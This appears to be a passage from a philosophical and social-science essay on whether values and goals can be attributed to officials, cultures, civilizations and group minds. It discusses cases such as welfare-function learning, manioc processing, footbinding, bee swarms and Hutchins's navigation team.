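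We make such assumptions about people all the time. If a man who is losing at chess moves his queen to a square where his opponent can take it, we conclude that he overlooked something, not that he wanted to lose the queen. We know from our own experience how people make mistakes, and his groan afterward is further evidence. A mistake by a society is much harder to identify. Heinzerling and Morrall could agree about everything OSHA did and still disagree about whether the arsenic rule was an error.

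Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a slightly wrong model of how goals lead to behavior can produce very large errors in the inferred goals. One assumption they examine is the discount rate, which also accounted for much of the difference between Morrall's figures and Heinzerling's.

### Learning a welfare function

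In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) apply machine learning directly to officials' decisions to infer which measure of society's welfare the officials were maximizing, assuming they were roughly maximizing one. One of their examples is the thousands of decisions that U.S. health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools, which helped medically vulnerable people but arguably hurt students and parents.

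To make the question manageable, Pardeshi and colleagues consider only *weighted power means*. If a policy gives person *i* the utility *u*ᵢ, and that person's weight is *w*ᵢ, the welfare of the group is

*M* = (*w*₁*u*₁ᵖ + *w*₂*u*₂ᵖ + … )^(1/*p*).

The weights add up to 1, and the number *p* determines how much inequality matters. When *p* is 1, welfare is the average utility. As *p* falls, people who are badly off count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters. When *p* is 0, the formula becomes a product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight.

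Decisions put bounds on *p*, just as rules put bounds on the value of a life. If two people have equal weights, an official who prefers utilities of 4 and 1 to utilities of 2 and 2 must have a *p* above 0. If the same official prefers 4 and 4 to 9 and 1, *p* must also be below 0.5. If a third decision required a negative *p*, no function of this kind would fit all three decisions.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn the function from a limited number of such comparisons, even if some of the official's choices are mistaken. If everyone's weight is already known, the number of comparisons needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the population. If the algorithm must also learn the weights, the number grows slightly faster than the population. It might then need billions of comparisons for a country of 100 million people, unless it treats large groups of people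 as interchangeable.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm using realistic utilities for 18 people involved with a U.S. food charity, such as donors, volunteers and staff. Other researchers had estimated these utilities from each person's choices between hypothetical donations. But Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the decisions in the test. They chose a welfare function, generated noisy judgments from it and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. With enough data and little noise, it came close, though its estimates of *p* varied more when the true value was negative.

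This is good evidence that the method works on a decision-maker who has such a function, but not that any real official has one. The algorithm also has to know how each policy affects each person, and the official has to agree with its estimates. An official who kept schools open because she underestimated the danger to vulnerable people would appear to care less about them. The noise in the main tests is the kind of assumption about irrationality that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. It makes errors most likely when two options are almost equally good, so it doesn't cover officials who consistently misjudge one kind of risk.

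*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) raises the same question about policies based on algorithms' predictions. It argues that any such policy advances some social preferences, and suggests working out which welfare function a given policy optimizes. For example, a bank's lending algorithm might turn out to give more weight to homeowners than to renters, even if the bank's engineers only wanted to predict who would repay a loan. The weights could then help show who benefits from the algorithm, but nobody would have chosen them.

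### Whose values?

Morrall's figures show why it matters who made the decision. The median cost per life saved was $500,000 for adopted or proposed safety rules and $37.6 million for those aimed at cancer. Morrall attributes much of this difference to the statutes. Safety laws typically require "reasonable" or "practicable" measures, while health laws require something close to absolute protection. An official who considered a cancer rule wasteful might have had to issue it anyway. The rule would then be better evidence of Congress's values than of the agency's, and Congress may have passed the law with no idea what it would cost.

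Lobbying can also make it hard to infer how much an agency values a life. Suppose an agency rejects a rule that costs industry $8 million per death prevented. If it weighs industry's costs and people's lives impartially, it values a life at less than $8 million. But if industry has enough influence that each dollar of its costs counts as two, the agency could value a life at anything up to $16 million and still reject the rule. From the decision alone, an observer can only put a limit on how much the agency values a life relative to a dollar of industry's costs. To tell how much influence industry has, the observer would need other evidence, such as how the agency treats rules whose costs fall on people with no lobbyists.

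Sometimes no single body decides the final outcome. The EPA banned asbestos in many products in 1989, and a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because it disagreed with the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. The EPA's decision implies a minimum value for preventing a death, while the court's may reflect a different valuation or just a stricter view of what the agency had to prove. Treating the absence of a ban as the society's decision would be like saying that voters chose divided government, which can result even if no voter wanted it.

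Most Dutch parties have an official agency analyze their tax proposals before an election, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare the values of different groups. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Bas Jacobs, Egbert Jongen and Floris Zoutman (2017) calculated the weight each party's proposals implied for different income groups. All the parties gave middle incomes more weight than the poor, and gave the rich a weight close to zero. All the weights were close to those implied by the existing tax system.

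Jacobs and colleagues attribute this agreement between rival parties' proposals to political considerations, although it looks like the best evidence so far of a value that belongs to a society as a whole. A party that wants to win has reason to please middle-income voters, who are numerous, and to avoid large changes that would create obvious losers. It could do this even if its leaders cared most about the poor. The weights may therefore predict well what the next government will do to taxes, whichever party wins, without reliably showing what anyone in the country thinks a poor person's dollar is worth.

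## Purposes ascribed to cultural evolution and civilizations

Officials decide on rules and tax rates, even if nobody intends the combined result. But in most societies, nobody decided how people prepare food or whom they consider marriageable. Such customs changed gradually over many generations, and some fit people's needs so well that they look designed. An interpreter who can't find a designer may be tempted to ascribe their apparent purpose to the culture itself, or to a whole civilization.

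### Reasons that nobody has

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and its foster parents then bring it all the food. This is a good reason to push the eggs out, but the chick doesn't know it, and neither did its ancestors. The behavior spread because cuckoos that happened to push eggs out left more descendants. Dennett calls this kind of reason a *free-floating rationale*.

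The idea goes back to *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), in which Dennett defended biologists who begin by asking what a trait is good for. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had compared them to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who taught that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Dennett replied that assuming a trait is well designed is like assuming that an agent is rational. Both assumptions can lead to careless stories, but they can also suggest hypotheses worth testing.

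In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett extends the idea to culture. He contrasts a termite mound with the similarly shaped Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had reasons for the shape of his church, but no termite has any reason for the shape of the mound. Dennett argues that some human customs are more like the mound. Polynesian canoe builders could copy only the boats that came back from sea, so hulls might improve even if no builder understood why some shapes worked better.

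This way of talking has critics. According to Veit's *Agential thinking*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia" for treating evolved things as agents with agendas, and Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave neither good examples nor an extended argument. We could describe the cuckoo's ancestors without mentioning reasons. But even if free-floating rationales are real reasons, finding one doesn't reveal a belief or desire, because nobody needs to have had the reason.

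### Detoxifying manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a root crop. Cutting or crushing a root of a bitter variety mixes chemicals inside it, which release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the northwest Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fiber for a few days before baking them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the cyanide content falls at each stage until very little is left.

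Joseph Henrich made this case famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The early steps are easy to explain because they make manioc less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. The wait is harder to explain because it removes a small residue that could cause goiter or nerve damage only years later. Tukanoans would rarely have seen such poisoning, because their method works, and even if they had, they would have struggled to trace it to the bread. A woman who skipped the wait might notice nothing wrong and conclude that it was pointless. Henrich argues that people keep the step because they trust tradition more than their own judgment, and that natural selection favored people with this trust. He adds that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian method of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

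Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler explanation, that Tukanoans wait because the bread tastes better. They emailed Dufour, who confirmed that fermentation gives it a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture. Tukanoans prefer both, and often comment on how well a particular woman makes bread. Henrich reports that women spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying manioc, but most of that labor goes into the early steps, whose benefits are obvious, and waiting takes almost no effort.

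Mercier and Morin concede that this doesn't rule out conformity. Tukanoans may have kept waiting because everyone did, and then acquired a taste for the result. To test this, Mercier and Morin propose giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures to see which they prefer. Asking practitioners directly would also help. Wilson and Dufour, in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, studied Tukanoans' own perspectives using interviews, taste tests and pile-sorting exercises.

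Some manioc eaters clearly know that processing matters. A reader commenting on Mercier and Morin's article quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Rosling wrote that "everyone had always known" that manioc took three days to process. But after a terrible harvest the government paid record prices for processed manioc, and farmers who had sold all of theirs came home so hungry that they ate the raw roots. The quotation suggests that the farmers knew the rule but were too hungry to follow it, although the reader takes it to show that they saw no link between raw manioc and disease. Mercier replies that the symptoms were probably acute, whereas the effects Henrich thinks people can't see are slow.

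There is more than one possible reason to grow bitter varieties of cassava. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, compared yields in a Tukanoan settlement and concluded that the more toxic plants probably resist disease or insects better. Mercier and Morin mention that these varieties are also sweeter once processed. A farmer could easily know about the sweetness without knowing why her plants survive.

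### Testing for a hidden purpose

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, distinguish two meanings of "function". A *role function* is what something does in a particular setting. If you tighten a screw with a knife, tightening the screw is the knife's role function at that moment, but it doesn't explain why knives exist. A *proper function* is an effect that explains why the thing is there. People easily mistake one for the other. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* interprets the French sociologist Émile Durkheim as claiming that the division of labor exists to promote solidarity. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think he claimed only that it does promote solidarity, and was careful to separate what it does from why it exists.

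To show that removing cyanide is the proper function of waiting, we would need evidence of three things:

- **Variation.** Some households waited before baking and others didn't.
- **Transmission.** Daughters learned the method from their mothers or from other women.
- **Selection for the effect.** Households that waited had more surviving children, or more imitators, because their bread contained less cyanide.

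Dufour's measurements show that processing manioc lowers its cyanide content, and the African cases suggest that people suffer when they don't process it properly. Neither shows that this benefit kept the practice going. To show that, we would need to know what happened to households that skipped the waiting step.

The speed of selection also matters. In an invented case, 1% of households wait, and low cyanide gives them a 2% advantage per generation over the rest. If *p* is the share of households that wait, the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is multiplied by 1.02 each generation. To reach half of all households, it has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes

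ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232 generations,

or about 5,800 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If people instead copy the households with the best bread, and this gives waiting a 20% advantage, it takes about 25 generations, or 630 years. People have grown manioc for long enough that either is possible, but a visible advantage such as taste can spread a custom much faster than an invisible one.

Taste and safety could both be part of the explanation. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down each day in response to light. Their goal, meaning the condition they adjust their behavior to reach, may be a steady level of light, while the behavior's function is probably to avoid predators. Similarly, the goal of a woman who leaves her dough to ferment may be good bread, while the function of waiting is to remove cyanide. Waiting has that function only if the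 liking for sour bread spread because it kept people healthy; otherwise, the low cyanide content is a lucky side effect.

Some customs fail the test completely. An amulet can't ward off ghosts, so that effect can't explain why people keep making amulets. According to the sociologist Robert Merton, Hopi rain ceremonies persist because they strengthen kinship ties, but this claim needs the same kind of evidence as Henrich's. A custom may also have no function, since some customs survive by accident.

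### Cohen and Elster

The philosopher G. A. Cohen and the social theorist Jon Elster disagreed about how much of this evidence an explanation needs. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), Cohen argued that, for Marx, a society has the property relations it does because they help its productive power to grow. Cohen called explaining something by its effects in this way *functional explanation*, and thought we could have good grounds for such an explanation before knowing the mechanism. Suppose firms in an industry grow because producing on a large scale is cheaper. Managers may have noticed the savings and expanded on purpose, or small firms may have gone bankrupt while those that happened to be large survived. Cohen thought that if firms reliably grow whenever growth would cut costs, we can say the savings explain the growth even if we don't know which of these happened.

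He defended this view in a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that Darwin first came to believe that organisms have useful features because they are useful, and later discovered how this works, which vindicated the belief. Peter Singer, whose review had prompted the letter, replied that Darwin's theory makes it unnecessary to mention a feature's value to the species. To explain why giraffes have long necks, we only need to say how neck length affected the survival and reproduction of earlier giraffes.

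In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster argues that societies have no general mechanism corresponding to natural selection. Because natural selection acts on organisms in general, a biologist can presume that a feature has a function until someone shows otherwise, but a sociologist has to show in each case how an institution's effects help to maintain it. Without a mechanism, a regular link between an institution's usefulness and its existence might be a coincidence or have a common cause.

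Elster later required that the effect benefit some group, that the people who produce it not intend it, that the group not recognize it, and that it maintain the practice through feedback. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa agree that writers too often assume the feedback without demonstrating it, but they reject the requirement that the benefit go unrecognized. Few recurring effects escape everyone's notice, and claims about hidden benefits are hard to disprove. In the early steps of manioc processing, for example, Tukanoans can taste that grating and washing make the manioc less bitter, which is surely part of why they keep doing it.

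Elster also points out that natural selection favors each small improvement as it arises, even if that improvement prevents a better one later. This is a problem for Marxists who say that the state sometimes harms capitalists now to preserve capitalism in the long run, because that strategy requires foresight. It is equally a problem for anyone who says that a civilization endured centuries of hardship for the sake of later greatness.

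Even if Cohen is right about explanation, we still need to know the mechanism to find out what anyone wants. Managers who expanded their firms to save money wanted the savings. But if large firms prevailed because smaller ones went bankrupt, the savings still explain why firms are large, though perhaps nobody wanted them to be.

### Unity of purpose

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when biologists may treat something as an agent with a goal. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha's main condition is *unity of purpose*: the thing's traits must have evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, which for an organism is fitness. Genes in a plant's mitochondria sometimes stop it from producing pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so those genes gain if the plant puts more of its resources into seeds. We could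 therefore ascribe the goal of stopping pollen production to the genes but not to the plant.

Most groups of animals don't meet the condition because their members have competing interests. Okasha's example is *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees in which far more larvae develop into queens than the colony can use. Each larva may do better as a queen, but the colony loses workers. Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they are nearly as integrated as a single organism.

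Human societies are rarely that integrated. Serfdom benefited landlords at the expense of peasants, so even if it lasted because of its benefits, it did not benefit society as a whole. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that the sociologist Talcott Parsons and his followers assumed something like unity of purpose when they compared societies to organisms. Merton, they add, thought we should investigate how integrated a society is instead of assuming it. They themselves think it is as mistaken to ascribe goals to "society" or "capitalism" as to the air we breathe.

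A practice can also persist without benefiting even the people who carry it out. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which caused great pain and left women disabled. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families did this because other families expected it of a bride. A family that stopped on its own would have hurt its daughter's chances of marriage, though everyone would have been better off if all had stopped together. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and in many places the practice disappeared within a generation.

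Footbinding may well have had a proper function, since families copied it because it improved a daughter's marriage prospects. But parents who wanted a good marriage for their daughter could still wish the custom didn't exist. Saying that Chinese civilization valued disabled women would be even less accurate than saying that these parents valued the custom.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires too, and we still treat them as agents. He suggests that we could say a plant *tolerates* the genes that make it sterile. By the same reasoning, we could say that China tolerated footbinding. But if a civilization wants its useful practices and tolerates its harmful ones, no practice could count against treating it as an agent. Gardner (2019), reviewing the same book, argues that we should judge the concept of agency by whether it helps scientists form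 testable hypotheses. Saying that China tolerated footbinding doesn't help us predict when footbinding would end. Mackie's account, which ascribes no attitude to China, implies that it would end quickly once enough families promised together to stop.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe two signs of goal-directed behavior that would show that a society had a value of its own. They are *persistence*, or correcting course after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, or reaching the same end by different routes. A society that valued safe food would look for another method when the usual one became unavailable. A custom that people merely copy does not adapt in this way. When the price of cassava rose in Mozambique, the custom of processing it did not stop farmers from eating it raw. A ministry that tested crops and issued warnings might have stopped them, but the value would then belong to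 an organized group.

### Kant's hidden plan of nature

In "Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim" (1784), Immanuel Kant observed that marriages and births depend on individual choices but follow regular patterns across a country, much as the weather does. He thought history might likewise have a direction that nobody in it intends. He argued that nature intends every creature's capacities to develop fully, but that human reason takes so long to develop that only the species, not any one person, can develop it fully. He attributed this development to our "unsocial sociability". People need one another but also compete for wealth and rank, and the competition develops their talents and eventually forces them to accept laws, first within states and then between them. Kant compared people to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past the others for light.

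The purpose here is ascribed to nature, not to a civilization. Okasha warns against this kind of ascription in particular. He thinks we can often treat the products of natural selection as agents, but that treating the process itself as one tends to cause confusion.

Scholars disagree about how literally Kant meant this plan. He calls it an "idea" and a guiding thread for historians, which suggests a heuristic. He also uses it normatively, hoping that a history written this way will help bring about the peaceful order it describes. In his *Critiques*, Kant distinguishes *regulative* ideas, which guide research, from *dogmatic* claims about how things are. Elster uses this distinction to explain why biologists may presume that traits have functions. Natural selection justifies their presumption, but Kant had no equally general justification for his. A historian can look for evidence that rivalry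 leads to law, but she can't treat a war as a step toward peace just because the plan requires it to be one.

### Ord on humanity's character

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord applies the language of virtue to humanity as a whole. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength is growing faster than their wisdom and self-control, and says humanity lacks *civilizational virtues* such as prudence and patience. His example is that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure that new technologies don't destroy it.

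Spending more on ice cream than on reducing global risks doesn't show that humanity cares more about ice cream than about its own survival. Paying to reduce a global risk has the same incentive problem as cutting carbon emissions, which buying ice cream doesn't have, so people could spend this way even if everyone cared a great deal about humanity's survival.

Ord says that treating humanity as a coherent agent is an idealization that hides people's disagreements but helps in asking what they would do if they were well coordinated and cared about humanity's long-term interests. His claims are therefore mainly normative. Calling humanity imprudent means that people together take less care than they should, which could be true even if humanity has no beliefs or desires.

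### Hanson on cultural drift

Since 2024 the economist Robin Hanson has argued, on his blog and in essays such as "Beware Cultural Drift", that the world's dominant culture is changing in ways that may eventually destroy it. His argument relies on much the same conditions as the test for manioc. Cultural evolution keeps norms adaptive only if there are many different cultures, those with harmful norms shrink or disappear, and norms and circumstances change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

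Hanson thinks all these conditions have weakened over the past few centuries. Peasant cultures have merged into national ones, and those are merging into a global one. War, famine and disease eliminate fewer cultures than they used to, while activists change norms faster. Firms still compete, so business practices keep improving, but norms that nearly everyone shares face little competition to correct them. His main evidence is falling birth rates, which in more than half of all countries are now too low to keep the population stable without immigration. He expects that insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, could eventually replace the dominant culture.

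These are literal claims about how cultures change, and they don't require a civilization to have a mind. They are hard to test because there is only one global culture to observe. Contraception, women's education and the cost of raising children might explain the fall in birth rates even if selection has not weakened. Hanson's argument also requires selection among past cultures to have been strong, but a norm with the 2% advantage in the manioc example would take thousands of years to spread, longer than most civilizations have lasted.

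Hanson's advice to beware of drift is normative, so it needs a premise beyond the claim that some norms are maladaptive. Calling a norm maladaptive means only that the culture that holds it will tend to shrink or die out. Parents who choose to have one child may know exactly what they want, and if their culture shrinks as a result, that doesn't show that they or their civilization really valued growth.

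## Stricter tests for group minds

If we suppose that humanity intends to warm the planet, we can roughly predict what it will do, although hardly anyone wants a warmer planet. Strohmaier uses this example to show how easily the intentional stance leads us to see agents where there are none. List and Pettit would reject the ascription because some of what humanity does, such as closing coal plants, conflicts with it. Tollefsen could add Davidson's requirement that an agent use language, which humanity as a whole doesn't do. But these conditions concern only behavior, and some philosophers think we also have to look at what produces it.

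The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, whose nerves respond to radio signals from a computer on Mars. The computer makes the body behave like an ordinary person, so we can predict its behavior from the intentional stance as well as we can predict anyone's. Peacocke still thought the body was a puppet. Bruno Mölder, an interpretivist, replies that everyday psychology doesn't cover bodies with empty heads. That reply doesn't exclude loose collectives, since people routinely ascribe attitudes to crowds and markets.

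Functionalists can exclude the puppet by examining its internal workings. Tollefsen rejects this approach because she regards attitudes as dispositions of a whole system, not states inside it. Other defenders of group minds have adopted the functionalist approach.

### Huebner's requirements

In *Macrocognition* (2014), the philosopher Bryce Huebner accepts that we must be able to predict a group from the intentional stance if it has a mind, but he doesn't think this is enough. He starts from a theory of individual minds. A task such as making an espresso divides into subtasks, and those into simpler ones, until an on/off switch could do each remaining step. *Macrocognition* is his term for the same kind of thinking when the parts that do the work are people and their equipment. As Tollefsen explains in her review of *Macrocognition*, the group needs:

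- specialized parts, each of which solves one kind of problem
- local connections through which the parts combine their results into larger representations
- a simple "trading language" that lets each part use the others' results without knowing how they reached them.

Huebner also lists cases in which we shouldn't ascribe a mind to a group. One is an organization that a few powerful or intelligent people use for their own goals. Another is collective behavior that "bubbles up from simple rules" that individuals follow, as in a traffic jam. He also excludes a group if its members already have the kind of ability we want to ascribe to it, and the group does nothing more sophisticated with that ability than they do.

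This last principle is controversial. Blomberg, in another review of *Macrocognition*, points out that it excludes groups like the court in the discursive dilemma, which can award damages that most of its judges think aren't owed. Any judge could work out the verdict from the votes, so the court does nothing that a judge can't do. On Huebner's account, a group can therefore have a decision procedure and hold views that differ from its members' without having a mind.

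### A riot, a share price and a swarm of bees

In *Distributing cognition*, Huebner (2008) considers the riots that broke out in Los Angeles in 1992 after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King. On his account, some people at a peaceful protest were already angry at a legal system they considered racist. Their anger spread throughout the day because people tend to catch the emotions of those around them, as newborn babies start crying when another baby cries. Huebner thinks the crowd became angrier only in the sense that more and more people in it became angry.

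Reicher's appeal to shared norms explains why the rioters in St Pauls chose the targets they did, which contagion doesn't. But both explanations attribute the attitudes to the individuals, not to the crowd. Huebner allows that a crowd could have a mind if the people in it took on sufficiently specialized roles, though he knows of no example.

Huebner also rejects Surowiecki's claim that the stock market judged Morton Thiokol responsible for the Challenger disaster. Each trader could make that judgment, he argues, and the price was only the sum of what the traders did. This may underestimate the market, which arguably did something more sophisticated than any trader, since no trader need have weighed all the information reflected in the price. But the market would still lack the architecture, because traders all do much the same job, even if they specialize in different industries, and none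 of them solves part of a problem and hands it on for others to finish.

A swarm of honeybees does better. When a colony outgrows its hive, half the bees leave, and about 5% of these search for a new home. Huebner describes experiments by the biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues on how the swarm chooses one. The scouts typically find a dozen or so sites. Each returning scout dances to show where her site is, more vigorously if the site is good. Scouts almost never switch to another site, but vigorous dances attract more recruits, and the poorer sites lose support until all the dancing is for one site. The swarm reliably picks the best site, judged by such things as the size of the cavity and the height of its entrance. No single bee has compared the sites, so Huebner concludes that the colony makes the comparison.

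Bees follow simple rules too, so it isn't obvious why they qualify and a traffic jam doesn't. Huebner seems to count the bees because their dances carry information between bees with different tasks, and the colony uses that information to make a choice. But the distinction is hard to apply. In 2008 he mentioned mound-building termites as a similar case, while Tollefsen uses termites as an example of what the principle about simple rules excludes.

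Even the bee colony has only what Huebner calls a minimal mind. A dance both indicates a site and recruits bees to it, and the colony can't represent a site without also recruiting bees to it, so it has nothing like a human belief or desire.

### Scientific communities

Huebner tentatively suggests that some research groups in particle physics come close to having full minds. These groups divide the work among specialists, combine partial results into shared representations, and have ways of catching their own mistakes. Wringe, who also reviewed *Macrocognition*, reports that Huebner thinks research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has the right organization but research in molecular biology does not.

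Huebner doesn't count the Manhattan Project as a group mind because he thinks its structure served the goals of one man, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Wringe objects that someone who had to deal with the project might still do best to treat it as a single agent. On this view, we ascribe attitudes partly in order to interact with others, so we needn't withdraw the ascription whenever a leader's goals explain what a group does. This reason applies less to a crowd or a market, because there is much less to interact with.

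Huebner doubts that a large collaboration *knows* what it publishes, because often no member understands the whole project or can justify its results. Tollefsen replies that knowledge may require only a reliable process, and we could find out whether a collaboration has one.

These collaborations are organized groups, with committees and official spokespeople. The scientific community as a whole is looser. It has specialized fields that share results through journals, so it has more of Huebner's architecture than a crowd or a market does. But it does little collectively beyond what its laboratories and researchers do separately, and no process combines all their results into a representation that guides what the community does next. When governments wanted to know what climate scientists collectively thought, they set up an organized panel to write reports.

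### Fixing a ship's position

In the best-known study of distributed cognition, done aboard a U.S. Navy ship in the 1980s, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched a team of about five people work out the ship's position every few minutes while it was near land. As Blomberg describes the procedure, two people each read the direction of a landmark through a telescopic sight and telephoned it to a third, who wrote both directions in a log. A fourth, the plotter, drew a line on a chart for each direction. If a lighthouse lies due north of the ship and a water tower due east, for example, the ship is where a line running south from the lighthouse meets a line running west from the tower.

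Each step was trivial for the person who did it, but together the steps computed the ship's position. Huebner takes this as evidence that the team and its instruments formed a cognitive system. One objection is that only the plotter, who could read the chart, knew where the ship was. Huebner replies that the meaning of the lines depends on shared standards for drawing and reading charts as well as on the plotter's mind, much as activity in the visual cortex represents an edge because of how other parts of the brain use it.

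Blomberg accepts that the lines on the chart represent the ship's position in the team's workings, but only in the way a bee's dance represents a food source for the colony. For the team to represent the position as the plotter does, it would itself have to respond to the standards that make a chart right or wrong. Blomberg thinks the evidence for this would come from how the team deals with other agents, which is close to Pettit's view of how to recognize a group agent.

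Hutchins also says that a single sailor does the whole job when the ship is far from land. So the team works faster than one person, but it isn't clear that it does anything more sophisticated, which Huebner's own principle requires. Huebner could answer that each team member does only a small part of the computation, even if one of them could do it all.

### Remembering and solving problems together

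The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term *transactive memory* for a system in which people divide up what they remember and know who remembers what. In many couples, one partner remembers birthdays, the other remembers when the car needs servicing, and each can ask the other.

Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested this in 1991 with 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Both members of each pair studied the same material without communicating, and the researchers then tested them separately to see how much they remembered between them. Couples remembered more than pairs of strangers. But when the researchers told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, apparently because the instructions disrupted a division of labor they already had.

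People can also do better by working together. Huebner describes an experiment in which David Sloan Wilson and colleagues gave people a half-finished game of twenty questions and asked them to list every job that the first seven answers hadn't ruled out. Pairs who worked together listed 94.8 jobs on average, compared with 60.8 for pairs who worked separately and pooled their lists. When people could list any jobs they liked, working together made no significant difference. Huebner points out that these results show that people think better together on difficult tasks, not that the pair itself thinks.

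In *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone argue that we can ascribe particular abilities, such as remembering, to a group without first settling what a mind is. Following the philosopher William Wimsatt, they ask whether the ability depends on how the parts are organized. Rearranging a pile of bricks doesn't change its weight, but giving each person in a couple a new partner changes how much the pair remembers, so a couple's memory does depend on organization.

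Theiner and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people guessed numbers, received points for each guess and saw how their neighbors in a network were doing. If only one region of numbers scored well, groups did best when everyone could see how everyone else was doing. If several regions scored well but one scored best, groups with fewer connections did better, because people explored more before copying one another. The participants had no leader and no assigned roles, so even a loose collective can have a problem-solving ability that depends on its organization.

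However, the same is true of things that don't think. Whether cars get stuck in a traffic jam depends on how they are spaced as well as on what each driver does. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig replies in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015) that such cases establish nothing of substance about group minds. Solving a problem may require many agents, but it doesn't follow that the group is an agent too.

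### Two committees with the same members

Gilbert used two committees with the same members to argue that a group's view is more than the views of its members. Strohmaier uses a similar case against interpretivism. A philosophy department chooses its committees by drawing names at random, and the same five people end up as the members of both the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. They send everyone an unsigned invitation to the pub. The public engagement committee decided to send it, but an observer can't tell this from outward behavior, because the same five people carry out whatever either committee does.

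An interpretivist can answer that the committees have different dispositions. If someone asked who was behind the invitation, the public engagement committee would admit it. Strohmaier therefore changes the example so that nobody could ask:

1. Under the university's odd rules, each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to.
2. At a joint meeting, a member announces that the committees will toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other.
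3. The coin lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist.

Before the toss, neither committee was disposed to say which intention it would form, and afterward neither committee exists, so neither can report what it intended. Yet the five people who were there know what each committee intended. Strohmaier concludes that the difference must lie in the committees' internal workings, which a functionalist can appeal to but an interpretivist can't.

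Interpretivists could say that there is no fact about which committee intended what, but this is hard to maintain when five witnesses all give the same account. A better reply is that the same problem arises for individuals. A woman could let a coin decide which of two things to intend, and die as it landed. She would leave no relevant behavior either, and an interpretivist would presumably ascribe to her whatever intention she would have acted on if she had lived. Strohmaier doesn't allow dispositions that can never show themselves. If that restriction is right, his example also counts against interpretivism about people. If it is too strict, the committees still differ, but in a way that would have shown up in behavior.

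Corver's internalist interpretivism offers another way to avoid the problem, because it allows the interpreter to listen to the meeting. Strohmaier thinks interpretivism is no longer an interesting alternative to functionalism if it allows this. But Corver could still hold that the committees have whichever intentions make the best sense of all the evidence, without requiring some state inside them to play a particular causal role. This reply isn't available on the minimal view, where all that matters is whether the intentional stance predicts what the group does.

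Both theories have more trouble with loose collectives. The same people may be a town's voters, its shoppers and the crowd at its football ground. If they all stay at home one Saturday, we can't tell from their behavior which of these collectives wanted to stay there. Looking at how the collectives work internally doesn't help, because none of them held a meeting to decide.

### Individual minds that depend on groups

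Robert Rupert argues, in papers such as *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014), that we don't need group minds to explain what groups do. On his view, we can explain everything the navigation team does by what the sailors perceive, believe and intend, together with the phone calls, log entries and pencil lines that pass between them. A further belief of the team's own would explain nothing more. Backes makes a similar argument about prediction, but Rupert's also applies to theories based on how a group works internally, such as Huebner's.

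According to Blomberg, Huebner responds to this kind of objection by arguing that it would eliminate individual minds too, much as Dennett's defenders might respond to the Martians. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because explaining a group's behavior in terms of sailors already involves beliefs, whereas neurons can explain a person's behavior without mentioning them. Huebner partly concedes this when he refuses to ascribe to a group what its members can already do. His strongest cases are therefore those in which the group represents something that no member does, as the bees apparently do when they compare nest sites.

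Robert A. Wilson takes a position between the two. According to his *social manifestation hypothesis*, only individuals have minds, but some of their mental abilities and states appear only when they are part of a group. Someone who would never consider smashing a bank's window alone may do it during a riot. Wilson would explain this by how the crowd affects her, without ascribing a mind to the crowd. Wegner's experiment also fits this view, since each partner may learn less about some topics because they can rely on the other to remember them.

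Wilson's view, unlike Quinton's, doesn't treat the members' attitudes as independent of the group. It is also a serious rival to the minimal view. If people's attitudes change predictably when they join a crowd, an observer who knows this can explain why the crowd acts as a unit without ascribing a collective desire to it.

### Agency and consciousness without belief

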